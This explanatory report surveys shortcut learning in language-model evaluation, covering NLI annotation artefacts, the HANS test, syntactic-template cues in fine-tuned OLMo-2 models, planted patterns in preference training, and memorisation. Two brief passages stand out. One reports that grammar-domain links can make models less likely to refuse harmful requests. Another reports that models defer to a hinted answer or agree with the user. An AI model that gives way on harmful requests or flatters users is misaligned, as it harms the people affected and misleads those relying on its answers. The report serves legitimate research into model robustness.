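# Shortcuts learned in training and shortcuts created by prompts in language model evaluation

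## What is a shortcut, and in what two ways can a model come to use one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. To measure an ability, such as drawing inferences or judging the tone of a review, researchers give the model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and count how many it gets right. If some simple feature of the questions happens to go with the right answers, a model can score well by following that feature, even if it lacks the ability. It will then go wrong on questions where the feature no longer goes with the right answer. Researchers call such a decision rule a shortcut, and the feature it follows is the cue.

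### Why an ordinary test misses shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcuts that later work on language models borrows. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the arrangement changed. It had learned to use the positions of the shapes, which were enough to tell stars from moons in the training pictures.

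At least three rules would have solved the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into nested sets. Only some possible rules solve the training data, only some of those also solve a test set drawn from the same source, and fewer still also work on data built in a different way. The intended rule is in this last set. A shortcut solves the same-source test but fails on the different data. A same-source test of any size therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both give the right answers on it. People also have to say which rule they intended, since nothing in the star pictures shows that it was shape.

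A shortcut arises when the data contain a cue and the model bases its rule on that cue. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, and a network that fails to recognise a cow on a beach has relied on the grass. Collecting more photographs does not by itself remove the cue, because large collections have systematic biases too.

Shortcuts also occur in language tasks. BERT, an early and widely used language model, could beat chance on a test of argument comprehension just by detecting the word "not". Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology for such cases, saying that we should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result. A rule that barely beats chance does not adequately explain a near-perfect score, so anyone who suspects a shortcut still has to show that the cue is strong enough to produce the score.

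*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) groups the cues in language tasks into a few families. These cues can be single words that go with one answer, such as "never", many words shared between two texts, the answer's usual position in a passage, or the style of writing. The review deals mainly with models of under a billion parameters, small by present standards, which developers adapted to one task at a time. That is one of the two ways to adapt a model that this report distinguishes.

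### Two models with the same fault

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these weights by comparing the model's predictions with the correct continuations or labels and adjusting the weights to reduce the error, called the loss. Pre-training on a large amount of text comes first. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples or instructions, may follow.

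The prompt is everything the model receives when someone uses it. In a test, it contains the test item, set into a template of fixed wording and layout, and often some demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the question. A model can pick up a task from demonstrations alone, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) treats in-context learning and fine-tuning as alternative strategies for adapting a pre-trained model to a task. A model can come to use a shortcut through either one.

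A natural language inference (NLI) model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. If "not" appears far more often in contradictions than in other training examples, the model can learn to lower its loss by predicting "contradiction" for any hypothesis that contains "not". It would then predict "contradiction" for the premise "A woman is playing the violin" and the hypothesis "The woman is not asleep", even though the hypothesis follows from the premise.

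Now suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and its weights don't link the word "movie" to praise. Its prompt contains four solved examples, and both of the positive ones end with "movie". When given the review "Two hours of dull, lifeless movie", the model answers "positive". The trigger word comes from an example in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023).

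In both cases the cue is in the input, but the rule linking it to the answer comes from a different source. The NLI model has the rule "not means contradiction" in its weights and will keep applying it when someone rewords the instructions or changes the layout. A shortcut is training-induced when its rule persists like this through reasonable changes to the prompt. The review model took "movie means positive" from the demonstrations and loses the rule when someone swaps them for others. This is a prompt-based shortcut, a term that also covers shortcuts that depend on the wording, layout or hints of a particular prompt.

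The cue alone is never enough to tell whether a model learned a shortcut in training or picked it up from the prompt. For example, if every contradiction among the demonstrations in an NLI prompt contains "not", a model with no earlier tendency to link "not" with contradiction might start to do so. Its wrong answers would look the same as those of a model that learned the rule in training.

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, produced both situations in one small system. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on long sequences of labelled bird pictures, each ending in a picture to classify as landbird or waterbird. Most pictures showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. Because the link between picture and label was the same in every sequence, the network stored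 it in its weights and ignored the examples. On the combination of bird and background it handled worst, 512 examples in the context helped it no more than two did. The researchers then scrambled the order of the numbers encoding the pictures, differently for each sequence, so that the network could not use a stored link and had to infer one from the examples. It did, but a gap of about five percentage points remained between the common and the worst-handled combinations.

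This was a purpose-built network of 80 million parameters working on image features, so the numbers do not carry over to a deployed language model. The experiment does show that the training regime determined whether the network used its context at all. In-context learning is itself a product of training, so a prompt-based rule still depends on training. Calling the rule prompt-based means only that the particular link, "movie" to "positive", was not in the weights before the prompt.

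### Where the cue lies and where the rule comes from

To classify a case, it helps to ask whether the cue is in the test item itself or in the prompt around it, and whether the rule comes from the model's weights or from the context.

| | Rule comes from the weights | Rule comes from the context |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue lies in the test item** | The hypothesis contains "not", and the model answers "contradiction" because its training data rewarded this | The review ends in "movie", and the model answers "positive" because every positive demonstration ended that way |
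| **Cue lies in the prompt around the item** | The template lists lettered options, and the model leans towards A because of a habit formed in training | Most demonstrations have the answer A, and the model answers A because of that run |

The two cases in the bottom row can produce the same output, a string of A's. Removing or rebalancing the demonstrations can distinguish them, because this should eliminate the bias toward A only if the demonstrations, rather than training, caused it.

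A trained preference for option A is hard to classify. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) lists "prefer option A" among the heuristics that models use because they reduce training loss, which puts the rule in the weights. Yet the preference can only affect an answer when the template sets out lettered options, and it has no effect if the same question is presented as a blank to fill in. The shortcut therefore partly fits both definitions. It survives rewording, as a training-induced shortcut should, but a change of layout can remove it, as it can a prompt-based one. A sensible description says both that the shortcut formed in training and that the layout triggers it, because an evaluator who reports only one of these will mislead some readers about the remedy.

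If a model often answers A, that alone doesn't show that it learned the shortcut in training, because the prompt can have a similar effect. The cause may be demonstrations whose answers are mostly A, or even irrelevant text. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports that prompts deliberately unrelated to the task can lead models to repeatedly choose the first answer option without instructing them to.

Hints raise a milder form of the same difficulty. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) adds the sentence "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C" to a prompt and treats it as a shortcut feature. The model has no particular reason to say C without that sentence, so the shortcut counts as prompt-based. But the model may well have learned to defer in training, and Matton and colleagues list agreeing with the user alongside the preference for A.

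### How the literature draws the line

For some years nearly all the work on shortcuts concerned training, so there was little need to distinguish the two ways. Du and colleagues trace shortcuts to skewed datasets, properties of the model and the fine-tuning procedure, and discuss prompting without fine-tuning only briefly, near the end. Tang and colleagues describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first to examine shortcut learning in a "non-training setting". They planted cues in demonstrations without updating the weights. The distinction there is procedural and depends on whether the experimenter updates the parameters.

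*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), divides shortcuts into "instinctive" and "acquired" ones. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences a model already has, whatever the demonstrations contain. They include a preference for certain label words, reliance on prior knowledge about the subject, and a tendency to give a superficial answer when the task needs several steps of reasoning. Acquired shortcuts are patterns the model picks up from the demonstrations. These can involve words, concepts, overlap between two texts, the position of a segment within a text, style, or the mix of answers in the demonstrations. The survey discusses negation words as acquired shortcuts, but "not" is also the standard example of a cue learned in training, so the same cue can belong to either kind.

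The survey classifies sensitivity to format as "instinctive", along with a preference for the first or last answer option. One example is the change in performance when "Passage: text" becomes "Passage text". The reasoning is that these effects do not depend on what the text is about, so they must reflect something in the model. This is reasonable, but the category also includes sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations, which stretches the survey's description of instinctive preferences as ones that the demonstrations do not influence. A change caused by shuffling four demonstrations counts as instinctive, while a bias caused by giving three of the four the same answer counts as acquired. The distinction is of little help to an evaluator who wants to know whether an error will survive a new prompt, because a format effect may originate in training and still disappear when the colon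 is restored.

Song and colleagues concede that instinctive shortcuts may make it easier for a model to acquire shortcuts from demonstrations, so a study that looks only at acquired shortcuts may reach biased conclusions unless it controls for instinctive ones. Si, Friedman and colleagues provide direct evidence for such an influence in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave GPT-3 models demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well, yet the models showed clear preferences between the features. In the film-review case, both the sentiment of the examples and the word "movie" fit the labels. The feature a model uses will depend partly on its training, even though the link from "movie" to "positive" comes from the prompt.

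### What follows for the repair

The distinction matters mostly because the two kinds of shortcut have different remedies. If a shortcut comes from four badly chosen demonstrations in the prompt, the remedy is to choose others or mask the word the model relies on, and retraining would waste money. If the shortcut is in the weights, a better prompt may hide it in one test but leave it in place for the next, so the usual advice is to change the data or the training. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* that this is difficult because examples that encourage a shortcut reduce the training loss efficiently, so they look like good examples by the ordinary measures. They propose detecting these examples by the direction in which each one pushes the weights, and altering the training updates accordingly. Song and colleagues add that fine-tuning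 a large model to remove shortcuts is expensive and can make it lose some of what it had learned, which is why few studies try it.

The pairing of remedies has an exception. Matton and colleagues remove the effect of a trained shortcut at test time, without access to the model's weights. A second model writes a version of each test item for every value of the cue. For example, if the task is to name the occupation in a biography and the cue is gender, the second model changes the names and pronouns but keeps the job description the same. The trained model answers every version, and the method takes a weighted average of the answers.

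Their analysis also gives an exact picture of what a trained shortcut does. Let $f^*(x)$ be the probability of a label judged from the relevant content alone, and $M(x_s)$ the trained model's probability for the version of the text with cue value $s$. If the model reproduces the probabilities of its training data, and cue and content are independent once the label is given, then

$$\operatorname{logit} M(x_s) = \operatorname{logit} f^*(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{label})}{P(s \mid \text{other label})}$$

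where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The cue adds a fixed push to the log-odds, whatever the item says.

Suppose, as an invented example, that "not" appears in 30% of the contradictions in the training data and in 10% of the other hypotheses. If an item's content makes contradiction as likely as not, the model should give contradiction a probability of 50%. Including "not" triples the odds, so the model gives 75% with the word and about 44% without it. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 59%, which is still too high, although equal weights keep items in the right order from least to most likely. Weighting each version by how common it was in training for content like this (here 20% with "not" and 80% without) gives exactly 50%. Users seldom know those shares, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probabilities the model assigns to the texts, and use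 equal weights when diagnostic checks fail. Across two text-classification benchmarks and six models, this combined procedure beat other test-time corrections and in many cases came close to fine-tuning on balanced data.

The method requires someone to know the cue beforehand and an editor that can change the cue without changing the meaning. This works fairly well for gender in a biography. It is much harder for "not", because deleting it from "The woman is not asleep" reverses the hypothesis, so the editor would have to find "The woman is awake" instead. The rule also stays in the weights, so the model can still apply it to any unedited input.

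## How does a model learn a shortcut in training?

A model learns a rule in training when the rule lowers the loss. For a classifier, the loss on one training example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, and training lowers the average loss over all the examples. The loss doesn't depend on how the model arrived at that probability, so training can favour a rule like "not means contradiction".

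The average also gives a model little reason to drop such a rule later. MultiNLI, a widely used NLI dataset with 392,702 training examples, shows how little. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the examples in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and fails to in 261. A model that gives entailment a probability of 89% on all 2,419, without looking any further, has an average loss on them of

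$$-(0.892 \ln 0.892 + 0.108 \ln 0.108) \approx 0.34$$

compared with 0.69 for a model that gives entailment and non-entailment equal probability. Getting every one of the 2,419 exactly right would save the remaining 0.34 on each. Spread over the whole training set, that saving lowers the average loss by about 0.002.

A model can get part of even this small gain from a second shortcut. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation, and keep its word-overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 of nearly 400,000 examples that count against the two rules together.

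### Answering without the premise

The first clear sign that such rules worked on NLI datasets came in 2018, when several groups hid the premise from classifiers. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always predicts the most common label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used an off-the-shelf classifier that labels text based only on which words and word pairs it contains. The classifier correctly labelled 67.0% of the hypotheses in SNLI, the Stanford dataset that MultiNLI extends, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

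The clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the workers developed habits that let them write quickly. For true sentences, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. For false ones, they added a negation or said that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Some habits may have come from the worked example in the instructions, which turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors" and, for the sentence that might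 be true, had puppies running "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. They involve sentence length as well as vocabulary. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and a similar share of those with five words or fewer are entailments. Even the most predictive single words are fairly rare, so the 67% comes from many small clues. This makes the artefacts hard to filter out. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed examples, and a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

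Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same check with a neural network on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, the network beat the score from always guessing the most common label, by the widest margin on SNLI (69.00% against 34.28%). Crowd workers' habits cannot fully explain this, because a program had converted some of the six from other language tasks. On one of these converted datasets, which concerns the roles that people and things play in an event, the hypothesis-only network scored 86.57%, above the best published result of 80.6%. In another, a program made the false hypotheses by swapping in words that did not fit. Some of the resulting sentences are ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations", so a classifier can mark them as not entailed without seeing the premise.

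To measure how far single words give the label away, Poliak and colleagues calculate the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

If the share is close to 1 for some word in a hypothesis, that word alone nearly settles the answer.

On the other four datasets, the network did no better than always guessing the most common label. One of the four is SICK, and Gururangan and colleagues report that earlier work on it found word overlap between premise and hypothesis to be highly predictive of the label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot detect this overlap, so a dataset can pass the hypothesis-only check and still contain a shortcut.

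Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own. A simple word-based classifier scored 82% on the GPT-4 items and 64% on SNLI, and BERT scored 88% and 72%. GPT-4 seems to produce much the same patterns as the crowd workers, only more consistently. The collection method can matter, since hypothesis-only models do poorly on the adversarially collected items of *Adversarial NLI* (2019). But the old datasets still contain the same cues, and in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the hypothesis-only model's top features for contradiction are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

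A good hypothesis-only score shows that the cue is in the data, but not that a model given both sentences relies on it. To investigate whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. They then tested three leading models of the time, giving them both premise and hypothesis. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%.

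They conclude that such models "rely heavily" on the artefacts. The drop of about 20 points is consistent with this conclusion but does not prove it, because the hard items may also be harder for other reasons, such as requiring more world knowledge. A score of 72.7% is also more than double what guessing would give, so the model was evidently making some use of the premise. To show that a particular rule caused the errors, researchers had to write items on which that rule gives the wrong answer.

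### Sentences on which word overlap misleads

Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses, presumably because workers often made a true sentence by deleting words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models had learned to predict entailment when all of a hypothesis's words appear in its premise. They distinguished three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before.

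| Rule | An example where it works | An example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | The banker near the judge saw the actor → The banker saw the actor | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
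| **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 10,000 examples for each rule. The rule works for half of them and fails for the other half, which serves as an anti-shortcut test (a test set in which the cue points to the wrong answer). They generated the sentences from templates and chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being implausible. They used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data.

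They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On the half of HANS where the rules work, BERT scored 95%, 99% and 98% for the three rules, in the order of the table. On the half where the rules fail, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. The only question in HANS is whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so guessing would give 50%. Scores this far below 50% mean that BERT was systematically giving the wrong answer. It got every example wrong when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer above.

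The sentences are not too hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with similar scores whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. However, every word in a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise, so a model that generally tends to answer "entailment" on short, artificial sentences would produce the same pattern as a model that follows word overlap.

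A rule like this could come from the data or from some limit of the network itself. Other researchers had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammar it needed. McCoy and colleagues tested this by retraining BERT on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples of the same types as those in HANS. The added examples were about 8% of the size of MultiNLI and shared no sentence pairs with the test. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score hardly changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). The same network could therefore store the right rule, but MultiNLI had too few examples that favored that rule over the shortcut.

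The repair only partly generalised. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another research group's comparative sentences, using word-overlap pairs on which the rule fails. The extra training raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. In a further experiment, they left some sentence types out of the added examples. Before the extra training, BERT had correctly classified every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". After training on added examples in which passive premises never entailed the hypothesis, it got every such pair wrong. The examples meant to remove one shortcut had probably taught BERT another, that a passive premise means no entailment.

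### A link between grammar and subject, planted on purpose

With HANS, researchers inferred a model's rule from its errors. They had not made the training data, and it had many other properties that might have mattered. Experimenters can say more confidently where a rule came from if they plant a cue in the training data and know exactly how it correlates with the answers. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, using much larger models and an unusual cue, the grammatical structure of a sentence.

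Shaib and colleagues describe a sentence's grammatical shape by its syntactic template, the sequence of its parts of speech. For example, the template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. In training data, some templates occur mostly in one subject area, or domain. Shaib and colleagues call a template $\tau$ spuriously predictive in a domain $d$ when it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole ($P(\tau \mid d)$ is much larger than $P(\tau)$). A model could then identify the domain from the grammar and rely less on the sentence's meaning.

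Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, which have openly available weights, in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models had already been pre-trained on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The fine-tuning data consisted of 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, each a pair of names such as Catalonia and Spain. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, counted as a domain and had one template that no other domain used. The wording was deliberately neutral. The template for countries used only the phrase "a fundamental association" to link a place to its country, and the model had to supply the country's name.

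After fine-tuning, the models had to complete five variants of each prompt. In the in-domain condition, a pair of names appeared in its own domain's template. In the cross-domain condition, the same pair appeared in another domain's template, so Catalonia could appear in the template reserved for genres. The table gives the variants for the country template and the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

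| Variant | Change to the training prompt | Wording between or around the names | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Similar words, same grammar | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Opposite words, same grammar | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
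| Disfluent | Random words, same grammar | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, different grammar | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact training wording, switching to another domain's template cut the model's accuracy by more than half. The smaller models and the versions without instruction tuning behaved similarly. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.92 to 0.51 for the one with 7 billion. The wrong answers also fit the explanation. Given Catalonia in the template for facts about what kind of thing something is, a model answered "province" instead of "Spain".

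That example also shows a limit of the design. Catalonia is associated with both Spain and the idea of a province, and the neutral wording doesn't specify which one is the right answer. Apart from the name, only the template indicated the type of fact, so using the template was a reasonable thing for a model to learn from its training data. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on fewer than 22,000 examples can store an arbitrary link between grammar and subject in the weights of a large, already trained model. It doesn't show whether a model would rely on the grammar when the words state the question clearly.

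### What the five variants are meant to separate

A model could score high on familiar prompts because it learned any of several things. Shaib and colleagues designed the variants so that each of these would produce a different pattern of scores.

| What the model has learned | In-domain scores | Cross-domain scores |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | The same pattern |
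| Entities by heart (Paris always goes with France) | High on every variant | High on every variant |
| Prompts by heart | High on exact only | The in-domain scores are enough |
| A word cue | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | Low on every variant |
| A template cue | High on exact and synonym, and also on antonym and disfluent | Low on every variant |

The antonym and disfluent variants are the most useful for identifying which cue a model relies on. A model that has memorised that Paris goes with France will answer "France" in any template, so its score will not fall across domains. A model that has tied certain words to a domain should fail when opposites or random words replace those words. If a model still answers "France" after such a replacement, and stops only when the grammar changes, the grammar is the more likely cue.

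Shaib and colleagues also express the idea as a formula. For a model $M$ and a domain $d$, they add up the probability the model gives to the correct name $e$ after changes that destroy the meaning of the prompt ($p^-$) and after changes that preserve it ($p^+$):

$$R_M(d) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,t,e) \sim X_d}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{p^-} M(e \mid p^-) + \mathbb{E}_{p^+} M(e \mid p^+)\,\big]$$

Here $X_d$ is the set of prompts $p$, templates $t$ and names $e$ in the domain. They call this quantity a risk, although it rises as the model gives more probability to the correct name. To count as relying on a template cue, a model must perform well on the meaning-preserving prompts and have a large gap between its in-domain and cross-domain values. A model that relies on a word cue could also meet both conditions, so the formula cannot replace the table.

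The fine-tuned models only partly match the last row of the table. The antonym result matches well, at 0.93 in-domain, the same as for synonyms. But to "lack a superficial detachment" from something is close to being attached to it, so the opposite wording here may not have reversed the meaning as fully as the design requires. The disfluent result goes against the prediction. Those prompts have exactly the right grammar, yet the 13-billion-parameter model answered only 13% of them correctly in-domain. Shaib and colleagues illustrate the effect with the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model answers "France", but such answers are the exception in their own data. The paraphrases break the template, so a model that relied on grammar alone should have failed on them, but this one scored 0.84. Most likely, the models learned to rely on a mixture of grammar and wording,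 and grammar strongly influenced their answers as long as the sentence was fluent.

### Looking for the same link in finished models

For models already in use, people outside the developer usually don't know which templates were paired with which tasks in training. Shaib and colleagues therefore used FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following training data that gives each task a fixed set of wordings, much as they had done on purpose in their own data. They tested OLMo-2-7B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick on FlanV2 tasks, including judging the sentiment of tweets and an NLI task.

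On the tweets, with synonyms replacing the original words, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain. GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini's from 1.00 to 0.44. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both conditions. On the NLI task, its scores barely changed between conditions for any variant, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had memorised entities.

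These gaps are much weaker evidence than those in the planted experiment because of how Shaib and colleagues define the audit's conditions. Without access to the training data, they count a template as in-domain for a given item if the model answers correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it does not. They then compare variants of the two groups of templates. If the model fails on a template, it is likely to fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for the first failure. Any model whose answers depend on the wording would therefore show a gap, even if it had never been trained on FlanV2. They also leave out items that the model answers correctly under every template, so the scores cover only items on which it is inconsistent.

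The results across variants aren't clear evidence for a grammar cue either. OLMo-2 scored 0.46 on the tweets with antonyms and 0.15 with disfluent prompts, both in-domain, which is closer to the row for a word cue. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on both of these variants in the NLI task but only 0.44 with synonyms, a combination that matches none of the rows. A capable model may also be able to guess the task from what remains of the prompt. In one prompt, GPT-4o-mini had to say what was "not the attitude" of a cheerful message, with the options positive, negative and neutral, and it answered "positive". The audit counts that as correct because it keeps the original label. The model may have been following a familiar template, or it may have taken the odd question for a mistake and answered the usual one.

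The main limitation is that Shaib and colleagues could confirm training on this data for only one of the four models, OLMo-2, so they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They also tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a case study on safety, they report that links between grammar and domain can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

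### When training rewards a preferred answer

Classifiers learn from labels, but developers usually finish a chatbot by training it on whole answers. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce good answers word by word. Preference-based methods use judgements of answer quality. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. In both methods, a model can lower the loss by learning any feature that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. For example, if all the good answers in the data contain a date and none of the bad ones do, the model can lower the loss by producing dates.

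*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on data with planted patterns of this sort. The study used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and nine training sets covering arithmetic problems, questions about a document and instructions with constraints. Each training set had two versions, one with the pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, in percent, for the 10% versions and then the 90% versions.

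| Planted pattern | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Arithmetic: every correct answer lies between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Documents: the answer comes from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
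| Documents: the chosen answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference-based methods are relatively robust in arithmetic and that supervised fine-tuning holds up better on documents. This confuses how well a method scores with how much the planted pattern changes its score. The preference-based methods score higher in arithmetic at both levels of contamination, so the pattern does not explain their lead. When contamination rose from 10% to 90%, supervised fine-tuning gained ten points on the restricted answers and had the two steepest falls on documents. The training settings also differed, with supervised fine-tuning using a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) four times that of KTO and nearly seven times that of DPO. Without a run on clean data, we cannot tell how much any of the methods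 lost to the patterns overall.

The damage seems to depend on whether the learned habit replaces the correct answer. A model that says "no answer" to everything fails an ordinary test, and this pattern produced the largest fall in the table. The restriction to answers between 1 and 5 did less damage. In the example that Shuieh and colleagues print, they met the restriction by adding a final step to the problem ("divide it by 20.0"), and the worked solution still includes all the arithmetic. A model that learned to reproduce such solutions would also have had to learn the calculation.

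An unnecessary date, by contrast, does not always make an answer wrong. The nearly flat scores in that row are therefore possible whether or not the model learned to add dates everywhere. Counting the dates in the answers, or testing the model on questions where adding a date is an error, would show whether it learned this, but Shuieh and colleagues report only accuracy.

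## Does a high score on damaged test items come from memory or from cues?

Training can also raise a score without teaching the model any rule. If the test items were in its training data, the model may remember the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and they can seldom rule it out for a benchmark as old and widely copied as MNLI.

Memory and cues can both produce high scores on damaged test items, which can make them hard to tell apart. Deleting the nouns from "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor" leaves "The near the saw the" and "The saw the". A reader could not tell from these whether one sentence follows from the other. Yet when *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman et al., 2021) removed whole classes of words from NLI data, fine-tuned models kept much of their accuracy. Either the models recognised the items from what was left, or they used a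 cue that survived the damage, such as "not".

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) revisited the problem, this time with large language models, and tried to separate the two explanations, memory and cues, which lead to different predictions.

| | If the model remembers the items | If the model follows cues |
|---|---|---|
| **Items whose text was in the training data** | They survive damage better than other items | They survive no better |
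| **Items that the hypothesis alone gives away** | They have no special advantage | They survive better, unless the damage removes the cue words |
| **New items written in MNLI's style** | The robustness disappears | The robustness remains |
| **New items written without the cues** | The robustness disappears | The robustness shrinks |

### What the models kept without nouns

The study tested eight language models, four with open weights and four that run on their providers' servers. For comparison, it included smaller BERT-style models, such as RoBERTa, fine-tuned for NLI. It mainly compares results on MNLI and Adversarial NLI (ANLI). ANLI's writers had to find hypotheses that fooled strong models, which should leave fewer cues.

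Because the systems start from different scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate retention, the share of a model's above-chance performance that survives the damage:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score on the damaged (perturbed) items, $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the intact ones, and $c$ is the score from guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. With three possible answers, guessing gives 33.3%, so

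$$R = 100 \times \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} \approx 72$$

A model that started at 50% would fall to 35% after the same 15-point drop, and its retention would be only 10%.

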